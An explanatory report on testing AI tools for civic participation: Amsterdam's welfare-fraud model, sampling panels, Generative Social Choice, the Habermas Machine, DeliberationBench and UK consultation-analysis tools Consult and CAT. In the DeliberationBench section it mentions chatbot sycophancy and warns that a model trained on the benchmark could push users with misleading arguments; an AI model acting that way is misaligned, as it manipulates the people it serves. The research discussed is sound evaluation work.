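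The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered it discriminatory to use age as a risk factor and considered the use of personal data disproportionate. The council also argued in its letter that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. In the Turing scheme's terms, the city had consulted the council about a high-risk system but given it no share in the decision.

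Two months later, the city's analysts found a bias that the council could not have measured. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprinted investigation by journalists who obtained the model and its data. The analysts closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants by giving some past cases less weight in training and others more.

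The city then piloted Smart Check on real applications in 2023. It found fewer false alarms than under the old method but could not establish whether the model discriminated. The journalists judged the system neither fair nor effective. An outside adviser recommended ending the project, the responsible alderman stopped development that November, and the city council agreed the following April.

The pilot's manager told the journalists that the Participation Council would never have approved it, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, and a panel that distrusts a system from the start can't say how often it errs. But the council was judging whether the possible gain justified the risk to applicants, and knowing the error rate wouldn't settle that. The alderman eventually stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination,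 which was one of the council's original objections. The Pittsburgh participants had a much narrower task, because the nonprofit had already decided it wanted an algorithm.

### How many people a panel needs

Suppose 84 of 100 randomly chosen residents say that a draft statement represents them well. Another random hundred would probably give a slightly different number. The simplest margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

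margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people. Here it is about 7 points either way, or 77% to 91%. The Wilson interval, a refinement that works better for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%, runs from 76% to 90%. That is precise enough to say that a large majority of the city feels well represented.

A random panel of 100 residents provides very little information about minorities. If 10% of residents are disabled, the panel will have about ten disabled members, though by chance it could easily have five or sixteen. If six of ten disabled members feel well represented, compared with 78 of the other 90, the Wilson interval for disabled residents runs from 31% to 83%, so the draft might satisfy most of them or fail two-thirds of them.

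To find out how many people a better estimate needs, turn the formula round and set p to 0.5, where the margin is widest. For a margin of 5 points,

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384.2,

so the organiser needs 385 disabled people. Only one resident in ten is disabled, so a random sample of the whole city would have to include about 3,850 people to find them.

| Margin of error for the group | Members of the group needed | Random sample of the whole city |
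|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 970 |
| 5 points | 385 | 3,850 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 10,680 |

The remedy is to oversample, or recruit more of a group than its share of the population. With 385 disabled residents and 385 others, the organiser can measure both groups to within 5 points using 770 people. For a citywide figure, the organiser must then weight each group by its share of the population. If 60% of disabled residents and 87% of the others feel well represented, the citywide share is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 87, or about 84%. An unweighted average of the two groups would give 73.5%.

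These margins cover only random sampling error. If the organiser finds the 385 disabled people through charities, the estimate describes people whom charities can reach, even if the interval is narrow. The formula also assumes that people answer independently, which members of a citizens' jury don't do after days of discussion.

A panel that looks for errors can be much smaller. Suppose the summary omits a point about parking permits, and one disabled resident in ten would notice. If the panel includes n randomly chosen disabled residents, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten residents and 95% for 29.

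## How do citizens test a component that drafts statements or talks with participants?

A panel can compare a summary with the original responses and find that it omits, say, a complaint about parking permits. When an AI system drafts a statement for a group to endorse, the group has written no original to compare it with, so testers ask people how well the statement expresses their own views. A chatbot that discusses an issue with participants may not produce a statement, so testers measure how it affects their opinions.

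### Drafting statements with a guarantee

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for an AI system to turn many written opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the group proportionally. Earlier systems could only choose among statements that participants had written. An LLM can write new ones, but it is very hard to prove anything about what an LLM will do. Fish and colleagues therefore first prove that a procedure gives fair results if an LLM can answer two kinds of query perfectly, and then measure how well a real LLM answers them.

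The discriminative query, DISC(i, α), predicts how much person i would endorse statement α and returns that rating, u_i(α).

The generative query writes a statement for part of a group. GEN(S, r) returns, out of all possible statements, the one whose r-th highest rating among the people in S is as high as possible. If S contains six people and r is 3, the result is the statement that best suits some three of them, measured by the lowest rating among those three. If r is 6, the measure is the lowest rating among all six, so the result is closer to something everyone can accept.

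Fish and colleagues call their standard of fairness balanced justified representation. If n people share k statements, each statement speaks for n/k people, so any group of that size with similar views has a claim to one. The slate fails if all the members of such a group would give some other statement a certain rating or higher, while every one of them rates their own assigned statement lower than that. Formally, a slate W passes if there is an assignment ω of people to its statements, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), for which no group S, statement α and rating θ satisfy all of these conditions:

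- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for every person i in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S

Without the equal shares, a slate of three statements could give two-thirds of the people one statement and the remaining third two.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back:

1. Use the generative query to write the statement that best suits n/k of the people who are left.
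2. Add it to the slate.
3. Use the discriminative query to find the n/k remaining people who would rate it highest, and assign them to it.
4. Set those people aside and repeat until there are k statements.

To see why this works, suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher, and consider the first round in which the procedure sets one of them aside. The whole group is still present at the start of that round, so the procedure could choose α, which at least n/k people would rate at θ or higher. The statement it chooses does at least as well. Everyone set aside in that round, including the group member, therefore rates their statement at θ or higher, so the third condition fails.

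### Six residents and a road charge

Suppose two statements about a road charge represent six residents, three residents each. To keep the example small, there are only three possible statements. X supports the charge because it would clean up the air, Y opposes it because low-paid drivers can't afford it, and Z calls for further study. The table gives the residents' true ratings, from 0 (the statement captures their view "very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

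| | X: charge drivers | Y: no charge | Z: study it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Cora | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Eve | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Finn | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In the first round, the procedure compares the third-highest rating in each column, which is 6 for X, 5 for Y and 3 for Z. It chooses X and assigns Ada, Ben and Cora to it. Among the other three residents, the third-highest ratings are 0 for X, 5 for Y and 2 for Z, so it chooses Y. Everyone gets a statement they rated 5 or 6, and the slate passes.

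Suppose the LLM gets one prediction wrong. Cora wrote mostly about her low wages and long commute, and mentioned only at the end that she would gladly pay because her son has asthma. The LLM predicts that she would rate X at 1. This lowers the third-highest predicted rating for X from 6 to 1, so the procedure chooses Y first and assigns Dev, Eve and Finn to it. For Ada, Ben and Cora, the lowest predicted ratings are 1 for X, 0 for Y and 2 for Z, so the procedure assigns them to Z.

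That slate fails because Ada, Ben and Cora are enough people to claim a statement, and all three would rate X at 6, but they rate Z at only 3, 2 and 3. The software can't detect the failure because it predicts that only Ada and Ben want X, and two people are too few to claim a statement. Yet 17 of its 18 predictions were correct, and its average error was only 5/18, or 0.28 points.

A single error is unusually damaging when there are few participants. If 100 people share five statements, one wrong prediction is less likely to matter, unless the affected group is barely large enough to claim a statement. Repeated errors about the same kind of person, such as people writing in a second language, could still deprive a large group of its statement. The proof assumes that such errors don't happen, so only human ratings can show how closely a real system meets that assumption.

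### The abortion-policy trial

Fish and colleagues collected such ratings in August 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They surveyed 100 US residents through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, and matched the sample to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants described their views on abortion at length, then rated five example statements and explained their ratings.

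To test the discriminative query, the researchers hid one of a participant's ratings, gave GPT-4o that person's other answers, and had it predict the hidden rating. Doing this for every participant and statement produced 500 predictions. In this blind evaluation, the predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

The order of the ratings matters more than their exact size, because the greedy procedure only compares them. When two true ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When both ratings were for the same statement, so that knowing which statements were popular couldn't help, it was right 83.3% of the time. But an average over 100 people can't show whether the errors mainly affect one group. Fish and colleagues want researchers to study bias against groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the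 process for high-stakes decisions.

The generative query was harder to test. The 100 participants never saw the statements that the system drafted from their answers, so the researchers scored the drafts with predicted ratings. For each of 1,000 random groups of four participants, they compared a drafted statement with the four that the members had written. The draft had the highest minimum predicted rating in 61% of groups, against the 20% expected by chance. The 61% figure is too high if GPT-4o overestimates how much people like its own prose.

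The second survey avoided that problem by asking people directly. Of the five statements the greedy procedure had produced, three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but favoured keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 US residents rated these statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from the same opinions in response to a single prompt. For each slate, the researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to give the highest average rating.

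| | Greedy procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People "exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| People "excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| Total for the top two ratings | 84 | 78 |
| People less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |
| Mean rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The 84 people rated individual statements, but the researchers didn't ask them whether the slate as a whole was fair. The researchers also assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings. The result therefore shows that the slate contains a statement close to most people's own views, even when each statement must represent exactly 20 people, but not that they would accept a decision based on the slate.

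The single prompt did nearly as well, and another sample of 100 might not reproduce a difference of six people. Much of the success may be due to GPT-4o's ability to write five distinct and recognisable positions. The greedy procedure's advantage is clearer in a further comparison. For each slate, the researchers looked for the largest group of people who would all have preferred a statement on the other slate, using the same kind of rating threshold as in the definition. This group had five members for the greedy slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, both well below the 20 needed for a violation.

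The group of five felt "exceptionally" represented by a statement that called for criminalising abortion in all cases. The greedy slate didn't include that position, because a group must make up at least a fifth of the sample to be guaranteed one of five statements. Five people in 100 would be guaranteed one only if the slate had at least 20 statements. Whoever sets the length of the slate therefore decides how large a minority must be to be guaranteed a statement.

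Fish and colleagues propose a further check, which they call "trust, but verify". After the system produces a slate, participants would vote on it and on other participants' statements. The organiser would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. In the road-charge example, if Ada had written X herself, Cora's vote for it would have exposed the error. The check can't find a better statement that nobody wrote, and it gives each participant more to read and rate, but it doesn't depend on the LLM's predictions.

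A larger survey would require another assumption, because the generative query needs information about everyone in the group and an LLM can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples of participants are enough, with high probability, if people's preferences have limited complexity. The sample size then doesn't depend on how many people take part. They think real opinions meet this condition, because their counterexamples require a huge number of statements that each appeal only to one small set of people.

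### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system, which works with groups of up to five people:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32.
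3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the candidates that come out on top.
5. The members rank these candidates themselves, and write critiques of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

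A full round takes about 15 minutes. The members' real rankings determine the outcome in steps 5 and 6, so members can reject the system's top-ranked draft. But they can't choose a draft that the predicted vote has eliminated, and an error in predicting one member's views could remove the statement that member would have liked best.

The reward model therefore needs careful testing. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the simulated vote did more than any other part of the system to make its statements popular. They also report that the small, already dated reward model predicted preferences better than a large general-purpose LLM, mainly because the researchers had trained it on participants' rankings. Replacing it with a newer LLM could make the predictions worse, even if the new model wrote better prose.

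In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the 5,734 British participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. The mediators were people playing that role in an experiment, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with a professional facilitator who can talk with the group.

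Participants also approved of the revised statements more than the first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in. Groups became less divided by the end, whereas people who only shared their opinions with one another did not.

The people who judged these statements had written the opinions behind them, unlike the second sample in the abortion trial. They could tell whether a statement failed to convey their point, but they might have wanted the process to succeed because they had spent time on it. A thorough test of a drafting component would therefore ask both the people who wrote the opinions and a fresh sample to judge the statements.

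The researchers also compared the wording of the statements with members' opinions. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. This is compatible with the earlier finding that support grew more for majority positions, because that finding concerns how people's opinions changed after reading the statements.

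### Does liking a statement show that people deliberated?

Statement Z in the road-charge example, like the bland statement about advertising rules, does not address the dispute. It is also the only one of the three statements that nobody rates below 2, so a system designed to find a statement that nobody rejects would select it. Tessler and colleagues found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but acknowledge that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland text.

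One remedy is to score a statement's quality separately from its support. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, uses a rubric for how specific and well justified a statement is. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair". An LLM judge assigns the scores, so they need checking too.

Some deliberative theorists have a more basic objection, which would apply even to a specific and popular statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the Habermas Machine and concludes from them that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure of deliberative quality, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and change how the system represents their contributions. One of the critics, Volpe, argues that the system is based on a misreading of Habermas, because he didn't think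 discussion should be steered towards consensus. Another, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing what a system optimises already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), early theorists who followed Habermas treated consensus as the goal. They expected people under ideal conditions to converge on the better argument, so agreement would be a sign that it had won. Critics have since largely discredited consensus as a measure, partly because people in politics have differences in values and interests that no amount of discussion can be expected to remove.

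In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) favours a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists have validated on 19 citizens' assemblies and similar events. Participants rate 20 to 40 considerations, such as "the charge would hurt low-paid drivers", and rank a few policy options, before and after they deliberate. Researchers then calculate two correlations for each pair of participants, one between the pair's ratings of the considerations and one between their policy rankings. Each runs from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. The index is highest when the two correlations are equal for every pair, and falls as the gaps between them grow.

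Suppose Ada and Ben agree closely on the considerations, with a correlation of 0.9, but rank the policies in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.6. The gap is 1.5, which suggests that they connect reasons to conclusions differently. Ada and Eve disagree about nearly everything, with correlations of −0.7 on the considerations and −0.6 on the policies, but the gap is only 0.1 because they disagree about both to a similar degree. A group can therefore score well on the index without agreeing on a policy, as long as its members share an understanding of what the dispute is about. Asking people whether they like a statement can't detect that shared understanding.

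Flechtner counts the Habermas Machine and the work of Fish and colleagues among projects that rely on LLMs to integrate people's perspectives without enough evidence that they can. His own evidence comes from 1,980 runs in which groups of five LLM agents discussed topics from citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored about as well as human ones for qualities such as respect and justification, but their index rose only slightly, and their starting views were about a third as diverse as those of human assemblies. These results are a strong reason not to let LLM agents deliberate in place of citizens, but they are weaker evidence against the Habermas Machine, where people supply the opinions and critiques and choose the final statement.

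The Habermas Machine's developers can answer part of the objection by making a narrower claim. Tessler and colleagues explain that they deliberately designed the original system to put fair aggregation ahead of judging the substance of people's opinions. In surveys afterwards, most participants felt that they had influenced the outcome, and many said they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers are some evidence, but people aren't always good judges of how much they have learned. Tessler and colleagues also concede that participants never speak to one another, so they may develop less trust and empathy than they would in a meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experiment's statistics and raises a similar concern about the human and relational side of democracy.

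Fish and colleagues present opposing positions on abortion side by side in their slate instead of looking for consensus, so a reader can see the disagreement. But their participants don't exchange reasons, so the abortion trial is better evidence about representation than about deliberation.

Researchers can also measure whether people accept decisions they disagree with, which is arguably a harder test than whether a group likes a statement written to please it. *AI and Collective Decisions* reports an experiment in which 181 people considered workplace policies such as a higher minimum wage, and all of them encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some, chosen at random, could explore a display of other participants' predicted positions, listen to recordings of their experiences, and correct the system's prediction of their own view. The option to correct it meets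 part of the demand that people be able to contest how a system represents them. Those who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's perspectives better, though they weren't consistently more willing to engage with them.

The objection therefore limits what a preference test can show, but the test is still useful. To find out which of two tools writes statements that residents recognise as their own, a city should ask them. To claim that residents deliberated, it also needs to measure their reasoning before and after, and show that they could challenge what the system wrote.

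### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

A city might also use a chatbot to help residents think through a road charge before they vote. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests the influence of this kind of chatbot by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

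Hewitt and colleagues judge a chatbot's effect on opinion against the change of opinion that a deliberative poll produces. People who disagree about taxes will disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on taxes, but they may still agree that a deliberative poll is a legitimate way for people to change their minds.

The comparison uses four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with several hundred participants. They cover 65 proposals on 12 topics, half of them about how AI chatbots should behave and the rest about voting, climate, taxes and benefits. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. These people rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation with the model. About three-quarters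 discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average. The others talked about travel, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), a pattern that chance alone would rarely produce. There was no significant association among the people who had talked about travel. The p-values don't measure how closely the changes matched.

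Similar changes in the average can also hide differences in how far apart opinions end up. Suppose three people rate a proposal at 4, 5 and 6. Moving to 5.5, 6 and 6.5 would bring them closer together, and moving to 4, 6 and 8 would push them further apart, but either change would raise the average from 5 to 6.

The standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 points in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points among people who discussed the proposals with an LLM, although this rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the LLM conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). So the experiment provides no sign of the depolarisation seen in the polls, but it doesn't establish that chatbots polarise people either.

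Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain this, because a chatbot may tell people what they want to hear, while a stranger from the other party is less likely to. They did not test this explanation. A city that hopes residents will understand their opponents has reason to be cautious about replacing group discussions with private chatbot conversations.

The researchers found no significant overall differences in how the six models changed opinions. The models initially differed on one topic, emissions targets, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The study could easily have missed modest differences, because each of the 72 combinations of model and topic had an average of only about 43 people who discussed their topic.

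Participants rated DeepSeek's conversations as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5's significantly lower on most of these qualities. An organiser who relied on satisfaction scores would have preferred DeepSeek without learning anything about either model's effect on opinions.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. A model rewarded for reproducing the results of deliberative polls could raise its score by pushing users towards those results with misleading arguments. The polls can also be wrong, so training might penalise a model for giving people accurate information that moves them the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences between a model's effect and a poll's one at a time, especially where the model's influence would benefit the company that made it. That concern could well apply here, since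 many of the proposals are about rules for chatbots.

All the data come from the United States. The standard also needs updating, because a poll becomes a poor guide as circumstances and attitudes change. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll, and they expect that many of the remaining questions will soon need new polls too.

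## How do experts test a component that sorts public responses?

Sorting consultation responses is easier to test than drafting a statement or holding a conversation, because people already do the same job by hand. Experts can label the responses themselves and compare their labels with the tool's. British evaluators have done this for two tools, Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), and both scored well. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether the experts saw the tool's labels before choosing their own.

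### How Consult sorts responses

Consult is a chain of instructions to an LLM, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT published the tool's official record in May 2025. For each consultation question, the chain has six steps:

1. Add background from the consultation document to the question, so that the LLM can make sense of short answers and specialist terms.
2. Classify each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
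3. Propose themes from batches of answers, using the classifications from step 2 to form the batches.
4. Merge similar themes.
5. Reword the themes neutrally, so that "the ban is unfair" might become "fairness of the ban".
6. Mark which themes each answer contains, and give a reason.

Officials approve the list of themes before the last step. The Incubator for AI studied this sign-off in 2025 during Consult's first live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials read Consult's proposed themes, sample answers for each theme, and a longer list of themes from before the final merging. They discussed changes as a group, an engineer made them, and they repeated this until everyone agreed. In one case they split a theme about all "protected characteristics", the traits covered by equality law, into a separate theme for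 each.

The officials found the work demanding, and it didn't get easier with practice. They couldn't change the themes after sign-off, so they felt the list had to be perfect. They also asked for more evidence, and the engineers raised the number of sample answers per theme from three to ten.

The final list still had gaps. When reviewers checked Consult's mapping, they added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. Consult could also use this label, but it did so only 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Sometimes the reviewers used it by mistake or to mark a negative tone, but other times they used it for important points that the list didn't cover. They later found most of the missing themes on Consult's long list. Either the merging step or the officials' own editing had removed them.

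The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes more, and advised other departments against making too many changes. A safer lesson is to try out the list of themes before making it final. The Incubator for AI similarly suggested mapping a sample of answers during sign-off so that officials could see how the themes worked in practice.

Six reviewers then divided up the responses and corrected the themes that Consult had already ticked. They did not sort the responses again from scratch, although a UK government press release could be read that way when it said that Scottish experts "manually reviewed every response too".

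### Consult's scores

The Scottish reviewers made no changes to 60% of responses, and Consult's F1 score was 0.76. The Incubator for AI called the theme rankings before and after the corrections nearly identical. On its example question, no theme moved more than one place, but the most common theme changed. Consult had counted theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277. Reviewers removed A from 84 answers and added B to 70. After all their corrections, B led by 329 to 250, so an official relying on Consult's uncorrected counts would have reported the wrong concern as the most common.

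The next live test was on the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence about water regulation in England and Wales. Two groups of experts reviewed Consult's mapping. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group on almost 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match a human. A fairer figure to compare with 55% is the share of responses for which each group left Consult's mapping unchanged, which was between 64% and 69%.

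The test also covered only part of the 50,000 responses. About 96% of the responses came through campaigns by four organisations, according to figures from the Independent Water Commission (2025). The Commission's staff used Consult for open-text answers that followed the official questionnaire, including some of the campaign answers. Policy experts individually analysed the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. Consult's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a long technical submission.

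The largest test was for the Department for Work and Pensions, which was consulting on changes to health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI had 125 people review 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In a "double review" phase, two people independently corrected Consult's mapping of 1,000 answers per question. In a "single review" phase, one person corrected its mapping of up to 5,000 answers per question. The median review took 19 seconds.

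| F1 score | Consult and a reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Work and Pensions, main consultation | 0.816 (single review) | 0.710 (double review) |
| Work and Pensions, campaign answers, double review | 0.46 and 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Work and Pensions, campaign answers, single review | 0.86 | Not measured |

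In the main consultation, reviewers left 73% of Consult's mappings unchanged in the single review, and pairs of reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time in the double review. Reviewers added themes about three times as often as they removed them. Of the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of answers to their question, the corrections moved only four by more than two places in the rankings. The Incubator for AI left out rarer themes because a small change in their counts can move them a long way, so this comparison provides no evidence about rare concerns.

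Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers as making a point that was missing from the list of themes. The themes came from answers that arrived before the consultation closed, so the Incubator checked another 200 answers per question afterwards. The score was 0.849, which suggests late answers hadn't made the themes out of date.

The campaign answers stand out because Consult's score on them rose from below 0.5 to 0.86 between phases, far more than chance would explain. In the main test, policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two phases, and the campaign test followed the same structure. Clearer themes or a change in how reviewers worked might explain much of the rise. Either explanation also weakens the headline comparison of 0.816 with 0.710, because the reviewers' score comes from before the feedback and Consult's from after it.

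Similarly, the rise from 0.76 in Scotland to 0.816 at Work and Pensions doesn't show that Consult improved, because the topics, themes and reviewers all changed. In September 2026 the tool was still being tested on a small number of live consultations, with a wider release planned for 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

### How CAT finds and maps themes

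CAT uses Google's Gemini models. After it proposes themes, officials read a random sample of the answers and revise the list. They must write a comment justifying each theme on the final list, and they can trace merged themes back to their earlier versions.

The experts decide how many answers to read using a calculator that the Department for Transport built from simulated consultations. In the calculator's example, 5,000 people have responded, there are 15 themes, and the rarest is in 5% of answers. The experts would then need to read 120 answers to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme.

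A rough calculation gives a similar result. If a theme appears in 5% of all answers, the chance that a random sample of 120 doesn't include it is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance of missing at least one is about 3%. But if a theme appears in only 1% of answers, the chance of missing it is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Officials therefore depend on CAT to propose rare themes. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that officials may read an answer without noticing the theme in it.

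In a blind evaluation, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that human researchers had identified, a recall of 75%. Recall ranged from 57% to 85% across 11 questions. Only half of CAT's proposed themes matched a human one. The others may have included real themes that the researchers missed or thought unimportant, as well as invented ones, but the test couldn't distinguish between them.

Recall rose to 90% in live pilots covering 32 questions, but the Department for Transport measured it differently, by treating CAT's list as correct once officials had edited it. A theme that both CAT and the officials missed therefore didn't lower the score. Recall was 100% in two of the four pilots because the officials added no themes, but they may have missed some. The department claims that human review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. The pilots can't establish that without an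 independent list for comparison.

CAT maps themes to answers by running several LLMs and assigning a theme only if a majority of them find it. Suppose three models each get 20% of decisions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. If they all misclassify the same sarcastic remark, voting doesn't help. Models from one family probably share some weaknesses, so the real gain is likely to be smaller. Still, the department found that voting improved the mapping, especially the ranking of themes.

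These are the results for mapping:

| | Blind evaluation | Live pilots (non-blind) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Answers | 9,098 | 720 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring may explain part of the gap between the two F1 scores, but the evaluations also differed in other ways. In the blind evaluation, paid online workers wrote and labelled the answers to eight of the 11 questions, and humans drew up the themes. The live answers came from a consultation on driving-test bookings and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. Social researchers reviewed the labels, and the themes came from CAT's own list, which officials had edited. The department also upgraded the models before the driving-test pilot.

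The department concluded that officials didn't need to formally check the mapping, and preferred them to spend their time on the themes and on interpreting the results. Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026) says that people review all of the tool's outputs, but reviewing the mapping is optional in the published design.

The department argues, in part, that officials see a confidence interval around each theme's share of responses. Those intervals show how much the share would vary with a different sample of respondents, but they don't account for the tool's mistakes. Suppose a theme is really in 30% of answers, and CAT maps it with the average recall (0.90) and precision (0.71) from the blind evaluation. CAT would then assign it to about 38% of answers (30% × 0.90 ÷ 0.71), which is eight points too high. The driving-test questions had about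 25,600 answers each, so the interval around 38% would be only about 0.6 points either way and would not include the true 30%.

The department had hoped to use the models' probabilities to identify doubtful labels. In its tests, however, the model assigned a very high probability to every label, including those that human reviewers considered wrong, so officials can't rely on low probabilities to find the mistakes.

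### Testing for bias

The Department for Transport checked whether CAT is less accurate for some groups. It used three questions from the blind evaluation, each answered by about 1,200 people who had given their age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. It calculated an F1 score for every answer and used a regression to estimate how the score varied with each characteristic, holding the others constant.

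The characteristics explained almost none of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.001). Accuracy was less than three percentage points higher for Asian respondents and those of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents. It was about one point lower for people whose main language wasn't English, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is reassuring about large differences between the groups in the sample, but the sample left out many of the people most likely to have trouble with such a tool. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were aged 70 or over. All were recruited through Prolific, an online platform, so they could write English and use a computer reasonably well. The human labels might also share the tool's bias, in which case comparing the two would not reveal it. And because the test covered only mapping, it couldn't show whether a group's concerns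 were missing from the list of themes.

Consult's test at the Department for Work and Pensions used real respondents to a benefits consultation. The F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers marked about 4.4% of answers from each group as not covered by the list of themes, which gives the Incubator for AI some evidence about theme generation too. However, reviewers saw Consult's answers first. If Consult misread disabled people's answers in a plausible way and reviewers accepted the misreading, the scores would still look equal.

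### Two people editing the same draft

In the Work and Pensions test, both reviewers in a pair started from Consult's ticks, which makes it easier for Consult to beat the human baseline. The Incubator for AI did not report this effect; it is an inference from how the test worked.

Suppose an answer about a road charge mentions four themes: air quality (A), low pay (B), disabled drivers (C) and bus services (D). Consult assigns A and B. One reviewer adds C and the other adds D.

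| | Themes ticked | F1 against Consult | F1 against the other reviewer | F1 against all four themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | A, B | – | – | 0.67 |
| Reviewer 1 | A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Reviewer 2 | A, B, D | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Consult's sorting matched each reviewer's more closely than the two reviewers matched each other, so it beat the human baseline for agreement. But it missed half the themes, more than either reviewer did.

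The same thing happens with longer lists of ticks. If the reviewers make r₁ and r₂ corrections to a draft, and s of these are the same, the number of boxes on which they differ is

r₁ + r₂ − 2s.

If two reviewers each make ten corrections to a draft and four of those corrections are the same, the reviewers differ from each other on 12 boxes, but each differs from the draft on only ten. When two reviewers make equally many corrections, each looks closer to the draft than to the other reviewer unless they share at least half of their corrections. F1 counts boxes slightly differently, so this rule is only approximate for the published scores.

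Overlap can be low because the corrections are matters of taste, in which case the draft was probably fine. It can also be low because each reviewer catches real mistakes that the other misses, which means the draft was worse than it looks. A comparison with the human baseline doesn't show which cause applies.

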